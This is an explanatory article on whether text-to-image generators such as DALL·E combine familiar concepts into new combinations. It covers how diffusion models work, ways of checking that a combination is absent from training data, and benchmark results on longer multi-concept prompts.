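# Can narrow AI systems generalise compositionally? The case of text-to-image generation

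## What is compositional generalisation, and how does a generator turn text into an image?

An AI system generalises compositionally when it handles familiar concepts in a combination that never appeared in its training data. The best-known example is an avocado-shaped armchair. In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL·E, a text-to-image generator, which is a program that takes a written description (the prompt) and returns a matching picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) listed combining unrelated concepts among the system's capabilities, and the BBC's *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu* printed the chairs with their prompt, "An armchair in the shape of an avocado".

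The chairs attracted attention because DALL·E had such a limited job. OpenAI had trained it only to produce the image that goes with a caption, using 250 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, and had given it no rules for merging a fruit with a piece of furniture. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) reported in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the technical paper on the system, that it generalised in ways they had not anticipated. When they asked for a tapir made of accordion, some pictures showed a tapir with an accordion for a body, and others showed an accordion whose keyboard or bass took the shape of a tapir's trunk or legs. The researchers interpreted this as a rudimentary ability to compose unusual concepts.

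However, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, noted that a Google search for some of the captions, such as "burrito animals", turned up similar pictures. This raised the possibility of memorisation, in which a generator reproduces a training image, or a near copy, instead of making a new one. Riedl also highlighted failures, including attempts to combine a snail and a harmonica, but admitted that he didn't know how to blend the two either. Some combinations are difficult to judge because nobody can say what the correct picture would be.

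OpenAI also filtered the samples it published. For each caption, it generated 512 images and displayed the 32 ranked highest by CLIP, a separate network that rates how well an image matches a text. The avocado chairs therefore show what DALL·E could produce with this filtering, but give little indication of how often it succeeded.

### Concepts and combinations

In this field, a concept is a property or kind of thing that can vary independently in an image, such as an object, a colour, a size, a count, a style or a relation. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* by describing each object with a list of variables, such as shape, colour and size, each of which takes one value from a fixed set. A combination is one choice of value for every variable. If the variables have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ possible values, there are k₁ × k₂ × … ×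 kₙ combinations. Four shapes and eight colours give 32 combinations, and adding sixteen sizes would give 512.

A model generalises compositionally when it produces correct output for a combination of concepts that was absent from its training data, even though each concept was present. Researchers test for this by asking the model for held-out combinations, which they deliberately left out of the training data. Coverage is the fraction of all possible combinations that appear in training. For example, training on 24 of the 32 possible pairs of shape and colour gives a coverage of 75%.

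In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators from scratch on simple geometric pictures. They use a grid like this one to separate four cases. Suppose the four shapes are circle, square, triangle and star, the eight colours include red and blue but not brown, and the training data leaves out the blue star.

| Case | What the training data contained | Example |
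|---|---|---|
| A. Seen combination | Both values, together | Red star |
| B. Unseen combination of seen values | Both values, but never together | Blue star |
| C. One value out of range | Only one of the two values | Brown star |
| D. Both values out of range | Neither value | Brown hexagon |

Only case B is compositional generalisation in the strict sense. Success in case A may just be memorisation, while cases C and D require a value the model had no chance to learn. To distinguish B from C, Sethi and colleagues ensure every value occurs in at least one training combination. Otherwise, a test on blue stars could end up testing whether the model can produce a colour it never saw in training.

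The precaution matters because formal definitions do not always include it. Okawa and colleagues count the values on which two combinations differ and call the result the concept distance, so a large red circle and a small blue circle are at distance 2. In their definition, a model generalises compositionally if it can generate a combination at a distance of at least 1 from every combination in training. Taken literally, this would also count generating brown stars and brown hexagons as compositional generalisation.

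Shapes and colours are categories with no order, so "out of range" means little more than "not on the list". For ordered quantities such as size, interpolation means producing an unseen value between values seen in training, and extrapolation means producing a value outside that range. In one experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the training circles had whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, so a radius of 12.5 pixels tests interpolation and a radius of 25 tests extrapolation. Because shape and colour have no order, their measurements of cases C and D use size, position and rotation instead.

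When a prompt describes several objects, the generator must also attach each attribute or role to the right object, which is called binding. Each element of the prompt that someone could check separately (an object, an attribute, a count or a relation) is an atom. OpenAI's announcement discussed the caption "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants". A picture can contain the hedgehog, all four garments and all four colours and still be wrong if the gloves are green and the pants yellow. The first DALL·E was unreliable at binding. When Ramesh and colleagues asked it for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters, or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

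### How a diffusion model makes an image

Later versions of DALL·E are diffusion models, and so are the generators in Okawa's and Sethi's experiments. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. It learns to do this from training images to which its developers have added noise.

The spoiling is gradual. In the standard recipe, which *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) sets out, each step turns an image x_{t−1} into a slightly noisier image x_t:

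$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise is added at step t. Each step fades the picture slightly and adds a little noise. After enough steps, the picture is unrecognisable.

During training, software adds noise to an image and passes the noisy image and its caption to a neural network, which has to predict the noise. The software compares the prediction with the noise it added, adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats this across the dataset and at every noise level.

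Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score, which is the direction in which each pixel should change to make the noisy image more probable. In mathematical terms the score is a gradient:

$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

where p_t(x) is the probability density of images at noise level t. The two quantities carry the same information, up to a known scaling and a change of sign: the noise points away from plausible images, and the score points back towards them.

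To generate a picture, the program runs the process in reverse, starting from pure static. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) describes each backward step as a sum of three terms: a rescaled copy of the current image, a move along the score, and some fresh noise. Sethi and colleagues used 250 such steps per picture. Different starting patterns lead to different results, so one prompt can yield many different armchairs. Many large generators run the whole process on a compressed version of the image and expand it to pixels at the end, which takes much less computation.

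The prompt changes which score the network has to estimate. For the caption "a red star", it must find the direction that makes the image more probable as a picture of a red star. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) defines ordinary, or "vanilla", diffusion models as those trained only on scores for conditions that occur in the data. A model trained on red stars and blue circles has therefore received no correction for its behaviour on the held-out combination "a blue star". It will still output some direction for every pixel, since the same network serves all prompts. The training objective does not determine whether that direction leads to a blue star. That depends on how the network's parameters carry over from the prompts it did train on.

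### How the prompt steers the image

Conditioning is the information that steers what a generator produces. In a text-to-image system, the conditioning is the prompt after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. The text encoder is a network, often a language model, that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. The list depends on the surrounding words, so "orange" can have different numbers in "orange cat" and "orange juice".

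The encoder can itself cause failures. Okawa and colleagues point out that a text-conditioned model may fail at a new combination because its encoder does not separate the concepts, rather than because of a fault in the image generator. Their own experiments avoid this problem by replacing the text prompt with a short code, such as 000 for a large red circle. Sethi and colleagues also give the model the requested values directly, as numbers or labels. Such experiments isolate the image generator, but their setups differ somewhat from the products that people use.

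The image network commonly uses the encoded prompt through cross-attention. For each region of the developing image, the network computes a query, which is a list of numbers that reflects what the region currently contains. For each token of the prompt, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights, and adds the weighted mix of values to the region. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that the queries change as the picture takes shape, whereas the keys and values come directly from the text. A region that is turning into the back of a chair can draw on "armchair" and "avocado" at once. A region that should become a red hat can also pick up "green" from the prompt, unless training has taught the network to keep the two colours separate.

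Classifier-free guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the program obtains two scores, one with the prompt, s(x | c), and one without it, s(x), and then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat{s}(x) = s(x) + w\,\bigl[\,s(x \mid c) - s(x)\,\bigr]$$

The user or developer chooses the weight w. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that w = 1 gives the plain score for the prompt, while anything above 1 amplifies the prompt's effect. If the score without the prompt would brighten a pixel by 1 unit and the score with the prompt by 3, a weight of 2 brightens it by 5. Guidance can only enlarge a difference that the network has already estimated, so a larger weight can't correct a poor estimate for an unfamiliar request. Consistent with this, Sethi and colleagues found that guidance did not remove the limit on how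 far their models could extrapolate size.

### Token predictors and combined products

The original avocado chairs came from the 2021 DALL·E, which was an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It built an image by predicting tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts the next word, instead of gradually removing noise. Ramesh and colleagues first trained a network to compress a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 image tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. They then placed up to 256 text tokens from the caption before the 1,024 image tokens and trained a network with 12 billion parameters to continue the sequence.

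The two families overlap. *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024), a survey, describes systems that combine token prediction with denoising, and others that process the text with a dedicated encoder. All of them face the same problem with held-out combinations, since a token predictor also trains only on the captions in its data. But an explanation of success that relies on scores and noise applies to diffusion models, and may not extend to the system that made the subject famous.

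Several current products are harder to classify because they join image generation to a general language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described image generation as a native part of GPT-4o, which also handles text, and claimed that it could draw on everything the model knows. OpenAI (2025) described this generator as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, which it called a diffusion model (it must have meant the later versions). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described a new "thinking mode", which can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before the final image appears. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, token prediction or a hybrid of the two.

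Even a separate image generator may receive help of this kind through prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or elaborates a prompt before the generator receives it. When Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DALL·E 3 for *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, the language model GPT-4 sometimes revised their prompts automatically. They instructed the system to use their exact wording, compared the final prompt with the original, and tried again until the two were identical. Without such a check, a picture of an avocado chair might be good largely because a language model had already described where the stone and the skin should go.

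### What "narrow" means, and why new combinations matter

A narrow system is an AI system trained for one kind of task, here making images from text. The first DALL·E is narrow in this sense, as are the small models of Okawa and of Sethi, which have never processed a sentence. A product that reasons and searches the web before it draws is not. The many diffusion models whose text encoder is itself a language model fall in between. They only produce images, but part of their knowledge of how concepts relate comes from a more broadly trained system. Evidence from the small models therefore bears most directly on what a narrow system can do, while any interpretation of evidence from large products has to account for the language model's contribution.

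The question matters in practice because no training set can contain every combination that people will ask for. Ten variables with ten possible values each already give ten billion combinations, forty times the number of image–caption pairs used to train the first DALL·E, and real scenes vary in far more than ten respects. Demand is on a similar scale, with OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reporting that its users generate 4 billion images a week. Okawa and colleagues argue on these grounds that compositional generalisation is central to whether such models are reliable. Where it fails, adding more similar data may not be enough, and Sethi and colleagues suggest that developers may have to curate their training data to cover the values and combinations that users request.

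## How can anyone tell that a combination is new to the model?

A picture of an unusual combination is evidence of compositional generalisation only if that combination was absent from the training data. For most well-known generators, nobody outside the company can check this. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, notes that Stability AI has not disclosed the training data of SDXL, a widely used image generator. A generator that draws a cat eating sushi with chopsticks may be combining concepts it learned separately, or it may have trained on pictures of cats eating sushi.

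The size of the training sets also makes it harder to tell whether a combination is new. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) list more than 5 billion training images for SDXL and more than 1 billion for Stable Diffusion 3, but have no figure for the competing model FLUX-dev. They add that large public collections decay quickly, so even an open training set may be incomplete by the time someone wants to search it.

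Benchmarks don't solve this problem. Sethi and colleagues point out that when researchers test a finished model whose training data is hidden, they can't tell from the score whether the model is generalising or retrieving familiar patterns. A model could do well on odd prompts because it combines concepts well, or because its training data included similar pictures from the internet.

### Improbable prompts

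People testing a closed model usually fall back on requesting a combination so unlikely that it probably isn't in the training data. How reliable this test is depends on how rare such combinations actually are in large datasets, which researchers can measure in public ones.

One measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

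$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

A value of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means less often. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) applies this measure to LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images, using the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times.

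A pair of words with a low PMI can still appear in the training data. Suppose two words each appear in 1 million of the 400 million captions. They would appear together in about 2,500 captions by chance, and a pair a hundred times rarer than that would still appear in 25. For two words that each appear in only 10,000 captions, the number expected by chance is 0.25, so rare words make a safer test of novelty. But the model has had less opportunity to learn rare concepts, so a failure is harder to interpret.

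Odd spatial arrangements are also more common than they sound. *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) combines 80 everyday objects with 14 spatial relations to get 88,480 triples, such as "skis above toothbrush". At least one example of 68.8% of these triples appears in the training images of COCO, a photo collection far smaller than the training sets of commercial generators.

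Adding more concepts to the prompt is a better way to get a new combination. *ConceptMix* (2024) reports that 1,000 captions sampled from LAION-5B contained 2.75 categories of concept on average (colour, style, shape and so on), and none had more than six. A sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out that 0.3% of captions have more than six, which would be about 15 million in a set of 5 billion. But the number of possible combinations grows so fast with each added concept that any particular long prompt is probably new as a whole, although the model may have seen each pair of concepts within it during training.

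Another popular test is to reverse a familiar scene, as in "a horse riding an astronaut", but these prompts are also hard for reasons other than novelty.

### Searching the captions

When the training set is public, researchers can search it for the combination. Bradley did this for a Matryoshka Diffusion Model, a type of text-to-image generator, trained on 50 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The search showed that people can't rely on intuition to judge which combinations are new. It found a precedent for "a cat eating sushi" in a caption describing a restaurant-like room with a mural of that scene, but none for "a dog eating a croissant" or "a horse eating sushi".

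The best candidate for a new combination was "a cow jumping over a candlestick". Two captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described the scene. One was for a page from an old book of crests, with a cow on one crest and a candlestick on another. The model still produced some plausible pictures of the jump.

Bradley's main text calls the combination "definitely absent" from the training set, which is more than a keyword search can establish. The search would miss a caption about a bull and a candle, and anything a caption writer left out. It would also miss similar combinations, such as a cow jumping over the moon, which is a common nursery rhyme illustration. Replacing the moon with a candlestick is a smaller step than inventing a leaping cow. The paper's appendix more cautiously describes the evidence as "far from conclusive".

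In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) searched on a much larger scale. They ran grammar software over about 1.3 billion captions from Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data to find triples of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". The software found triples in only 10% of the captions, largely because many captions are fragments like "Suki Round Coffee Table". The researchers read 100 of the captions in which it had reported a triple and judged that 36 should not have produced one.

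They therefore checked four of the triples with a count of zero by hand, including "man, hit, kid". They read samples of captions containing all three words and found no real instance of any of the triples, though they acknowledge that a sample could miss some. Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely drew unseen triples correctly, so in this case the search mostly showed a limit of the model.

However, some triples that appeared at most ten times still produced good images. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a model might draw a hound chewing a stick because it has trained on many dogs biting bones. They did not test this, but a search for exact words would miss such similar examples. Even an accurate count of zero therefore doesn't show how far a combination is from the nearest thing in the data.

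Software that labels the contents of images can supplement the captions. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues used such software to study CLIP, the network that ranked DALL·E's samples, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). They counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and the software also found it in the image. They looked for test items whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all in the same example.

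By this standard, 17–44% of items were new when the query was text, and 89–98% when it was an image. The researchers attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently. This suggests the method overstates novelty. If a training photograph shows a lamp behind a sofa but the caption mentions only the sofa, the lamp does not count, and "sofa and lamp" can pass as a new combination. An item with three objects also counts as new if every pair has appeared together but all three never have. The method covers only tangible objects because actions and styles are harder to tag.

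A single match in a caption search therefore shows that a combination is not new, whereas finding no match only makes it more likely that the combination is absent from the training data.

### Comparing pictures with the training images

Another approach ignores the captions and compares the generated picture with the training images. Comparing pixels would be of little use, because moving a teapot slightly to the left changes thousands of them. Researchers instead pass each image through a recognition network that turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which images with similar content get similar numbers. They then compare two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

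$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The training images with the highest similarity to the picture are its nearest neighbours.

In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) applied this check to a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million images in a thousand classes. In their system, a language model turns the prompt into a sequence of image codes, and the diffusion model turns the codes into a picture. They used DINOv2, a recognition network, to find the five training images nearest to each generated picture.

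For "a teapot on a mountain", they found no meaningful match. For "a bonsai", they found real bonsai trees, but ImageNet has no such label, so a search of the labels would have missed them. "A painting of a flower" was less clear. According to the main text, ImageNet contains no paintings of flowers except on objects such as plates, but according to the appendix it contains some, though none of the particular flowers generated. Whether the combination counts as new depends on how narrowly one defines it.

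The check also depends on how the recognition network measures similarity. If DINOv2 gives most weight to the object in the foreground, the five nearest neighbours of a teapot on a mountain could all be teapots in kitchens, even if a teapot on a mountain appears further down the list. The language model in this system also trained on 9 million captioned images from LAION, each converted into codes, and may have learned the codes for unusual scenes from them. The evidence of novelty therefore applies to the diffusion model, which trained only on ImageNet, and not to the whole system.

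Degeorge and colleagues trained text-to-image models using only images from ImageNet. They had software write detailed captions, since a class name like "golden retriever" leaves out the colours, positions and backgrounds that a prompt might mention. Their best model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.67 on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. FLUX-dev, with 12 billion parameters, got the same score. The smaller model can also draw a creature with a tortoise's body and a giraffe's head and neck. A model this good is very useful for studying novelty when its training set is small enough to inspect.

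But their training method weakens the test. To help the model draw several objects, the researchers used CutMix, which pastes a small copy of one image onto an image from a different class and writes a new caption for the result. A thousand classes form about 500,000 pairs, so if the software made one composite for each of the 1.2 million images, the average pair would appear together more than twice. The hybrid may still be new, because CutMix puts two animals in one frame without merging them, but a prompt that places two objects side by side is no longer a safe test. The versions trained without CutMix are better suited to that test. One scored 0.61 on prompts with two objects, compared with 0.67 for the same design trained with CutMix.

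### Teaching the model something private

Researchers can add a concept that the training data could not have contained, which spares them from having to prove that a combination is absent. Two methods from 2022, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, teach a trained generator a new subject from a few of the user's photographs. Textual Inversion learns only the numbers that represent a new word, while DreamBooth also adjusts the generator. If the subject is someone's hand-painted mug and the prompt places it on the Moon, the combination is new to the model as long as none of the photographs shows the mug there.

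It is still unclear how much of the result is new. The mug is private, but the generator has trained on images of many other mugs in many places, and may only have to change the pattern on one of them.

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) made the test stricter by excluding the whole category of art from the initial training data. They filtered out images of art and trained a diffusion model from scratch on 9.11 million photographs. They chose a text encoder trained only on text so that it could not introduce knowledge of what paintings look like. Then they taught the model the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, from 9 to 50 paintings each.

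For this step they froze the model's weights θ and trained a small set of additional weights θ′, called an adapter, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\varepsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t,C^*,t)-\varepsilon\rVert^2+w\,\lVert\varepsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(X_t,C,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(X_t,C,t)\rVert^2$$

Here X_t is a painting with noise added, ε is that noise, C is a caption of what the painting shows, and C* is the same caption followed by "in the style of V* art". The first term trains the adapted model to remove noise from the painting when the prompt includes the style phrase. The second term, which has a weight w of 50, penalises any change in the model's predictions when the phrase is missing. The model therefore associates the style with the phrase, while the rest of the prompt controls the content. A user can then request the style for a scene that the artist never painted.

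People preferred the adapted model's style to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time, though Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion's training set includes more than 191 million images containing art. But people chose the adapted model only 31.5% of the time over a stronger style-transfer method built on Stable Diffusion, so earlier exposure to art still helps.

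A manual check of 10,000 images that passed the filter found about 70 containing some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. At that rate, the full filtered set would hold about 65,000 such images. Even so, the filtering provides much stronger evidence of novelty than is available for an ordinary personalised generator, because the model was trained on almost no similar images.

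### Leaving combinations out of the training data

The cleanest evidence comes from training a model from scratch on data that leaves out chosen combinations. Okawa and Sethi both do this in the experiments described in the previous section. They generate every training image from a list of values, so they know which combinations are absent, such as a blue star. They don't have to search captions or rely on a recognition network to measure similarity.

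The researchers can make sure that each value appears in some other combination. They can also train several models that differ only in which combinations are left out of their training data, and so measure the effect of the data, which is impossible with a single finished product. By default, Sethi and colleagues also train directly on pixels rather than on images compressed by a pretrained network, which removes another way for outside data to enter.

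This approach makes the experiments less realistic. The pictures in Sethi's main experiments are simple shapes on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas, with no written prompts. Real objects can't be described by a short list of independent properties, and it is hard to say where one concept ends and another begins. Sethi and colleagues repeated some of their tests on textured images and at higher resolution, but they acknowledge that how far the findings apply to natural images is still an open question.

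Researchers can hold out combinations in real photographs if the photographs are thoroughly labelled. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as hair colour, beard and smile. They selected 74 combinations of 14 yes-or-no attributes, trained a diffusion model on 51 of them and held out the other 23. Fourteen such attributes allow 16,384 combinations, but researchers can use only the combinations that occur in enough photographs.

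The labels also limit what the experiment can show. The model learned one code for each whole combination, not one for each attribute, so users could not request a held-out combination by naming its parts. Wang and colleagues gave their method a photograph of the held-out combination and had it generate more images of the same kind. The combination was absent from the model's training data, but the method had an example to work from, which a person typing "an armchair in the shape of an avocado" does not provide.

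## How well do current generators combine concepts, and how much is the language model's work?

Most of the evidence on large, widely used generators comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for grading the resulting pictures. A benchmark score measures how often the pictures match the prompts, but not whether the combinations were new to the model. Good scores on unusual prompts are therefore only indirect evidence of compositional generalisation.

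The scores also need careful interpretation because many generators now use a language model before or during the drawing. A score doesn't separate the language model's contribution from the image generator's.

### GenEval and benchmark drift

GenEval, which Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt released in 2023, was the standard benchmark for several years. It has 553 short prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with a colour each. The last category is a simple test of binding, with prompts such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave".

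GenEval grades images with software. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, CLIP classifies the colours, and a formula calculates relative positions from the coordinates of the boxes. When GenEval came out, its grades matched those of human judges on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the judges were unanimous.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether that was still true. They ran the prompts through eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and ran versions expanded by a language model through six of them. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 judgements in all.

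| Generator | Automatic score (%) | Human score (%) | Human score with rewritten prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

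For the two oldest models, the software's scores differ from the human scores by about 3 points or less. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, the software's score is 17.7 points below the human score. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that the grading software stays the same while the pictures it grades change.

The detector had learned from the everyday photographs in COCO. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector found no table in a good picture of one by Bagel, an open model from 2025. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel drew the unusual combination correctly, with a toothbrush in the air over a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. The researchers' explanation is that toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms or hands, while birds tend to be in the sky.

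Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. The software scored Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, but human judges ranked it first. These errors also weaken a comparison from the previous section, where a small model trained only on ImageNet tied with FLUX.1-dev at 0.67 on GenEval. Those scores were automatic, and people rated FLUX.1-dev about 10 points higher than the software did. The audit didn't include the ImageNet model, so we don't know whether people would also rate the two models equally.

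With rewritten prompts, human judges score the four newest models between 94.8% and 96.7% on GenEval, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an open image generator, lists the benchmark among "legacy" diagnostics because its scores are close to the ceiling and its rankings can differ a lot from people's preferences.

### Longer prompts

To replace GenEval, Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. A program fills a template with atoms chosen at random from 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations and the numbers two to seven. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms, since "a" doesn't count. One of the ten-atom prompts is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". A prompt this long is very probably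 new as a whole, although nobody searched any training data for it.

For half of the benchmark, a person checked each picture against a list of its atoms. The atom-level score is the share of atoms that are correct, and the prompt-level score is the share of pictures in which every atom is correct. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts scored highest on both, with 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of whole prompts correct. It therefore got at least one atom wrong in nearly two thirds of its pictures.

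Some atoms are much harder than others. Without rewriting, Qwen-Image drew the right object 99% of the time and gave it the right attribute 86% of the time, but it got only 71% of verbs such as "chasing", 70% of counts and 60% of positions right. Gemini did better on verbs (87%) and positions (70%), but no better on counts. Many of the attribute errors were binding errors, with the right attribute on the wrong object.

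An earlier benchmark, *ConceptMix*, found the same decline with length. It starts from one object and adds k further concepts, chosen at random from eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relations. The language model GPT-4o turns them into a natural description, rejecting contradictory requests, such as a triangle-shaped person, but keeping merely unrealistic ones, such as a glass horse. GPT-4o then answers one yes-or-no question per concept about the finished picture, and the picture passes only if every answer is yes.

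*A Compositional Benchmark for Evaluating Text-to-Image Models*, a Princeton University project website, reports results for eight models. DALL·E 3, the best of them, passed on 83% of prompts with one added concept, 50% with three and 8% with seven. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 52% with one added concept to 8% with three. These models are old now, but the decline looks much like the one on GenEval 2.

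Human judges can also be unreliable on crowded pictures. With seven added concepts, they scored DALL·E 3's images much higher than GPT-4o did, and the researchers suspect that they missed errors. The checklist in GenEval 2 should reduce this problem because annotators have to consider each atom in turn.

### Do the atoms fail independently?

A prompt-level score of 35.8% sounds like a serious inability to combine concepts. But it could also result from many small, unrelated chances of error. Suppose each atom comes out right with probability p, regardless of the others. A prompt with n atoms then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.853, that is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten. GenEval 2 has equally many prompts of each length, so the expected prompt-level score is the average:

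$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} 0.853^{\,n} \approx 0.38$$

This is close to the 35.8% that people found. These totals show little sign that combining atoms adds difficulty beyond that of the atoms themselves.

The breakdown by prompt length is less reassuring. Kamath and colleagues report it for prompts that were not rewritten, on which Gemini scores 84.4% and Qwen-Image 82.0% at the atom level. The table compares the two models' scores from human raters with the scores those figures would predict if each atom succeeded or failed independently.

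| Atoms in the prompt | Gemini: predicted (%) | Gemini: human score (%) | Qwen-Image: predicted (%) | Qwen-Image: human score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 58 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 45 | 46 |
| 5 | 43 | 42 | 37 | 40 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| 7 | 31 | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | 26 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 22 | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

The prediction is about right for up to six atoms. Beyond that, both models usually do worse than predicted, and much worse at ten atoms. Each human score is based on only about 50 pictures, so any single row is weak evidence, but the drop is similar in both models.

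Longer prompts might simply contain more of the hard atoms. One can check this roughly by giving each kind of atom its own success rate. The flamingo prompt has two counts, three attributes, three objects, one verb and one position. With Gemini's rates for each, the expected success rate is

$$0.701^2 \times 0.914^3 \times 0.990^3 \times 0.867 \times 0.702 \approx 0.22$$

Other mixtures of ten atoms that fit the template give between about 14% and 27%. Gemini scored 4%, or about two pictures in 50, so the mixture of easy and hard atoms can't explain the whole shortfall. The likelier explanation is that each atom becomes harder to get right as more atoms share a picture.

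ConceptMix gives a similar result. DALL·E 3 passed on 8% of prompts with seven added concepts. It would have passed on 27% (0.83⁷) if it had always drawn the first object and independently got each added concept right 83% of the time.

Pooling the atoms also inflates the atom-level score as a measure of combination. A picture of the flamingo scene with both numbers and both relations wrong would still get six of its ten atoms right. Nearly every current model can draw recognisable flamingos, sheep and croissants, which shows that it knows the concepts, but the counts, positions and bindings define how this scene combines them.

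### Scores from 2026

Human grading is slow, so Kamath and colleagues supply an automatic grader, Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, answers one question per atom, and the grader records the probability pᵢ that it assigns to the correct answer. Two kinds of average then stand in for the two human scores:

$$\text{atom level}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{prompt level}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

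In one example, FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows but got the other five atoms right. The atom-level figure is 0.71, but the prompt-level figure is only 0.01 because it is a product with two factors close to zero.

When the grader is unsure, the prompt-level formula gives higher scores than a person would. If one atom in ten gets a probability of 0.1 and the rest are near 1, the result is still about 0.79, whereas a person who judged that atom wrong would fail the picture. Gemini scores 44.6% with this formula and 31.0% with human judges. Automatic scores from 2026 should therefore not be compared with the human-judged record of 35.8%.

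The most recent results are for open models. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, September 2026) reported overall automatic scores of 83.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 78.0% for Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image. These appear to be atom-level averages, and Gemini's comparable score a year earlier was 82.8%.

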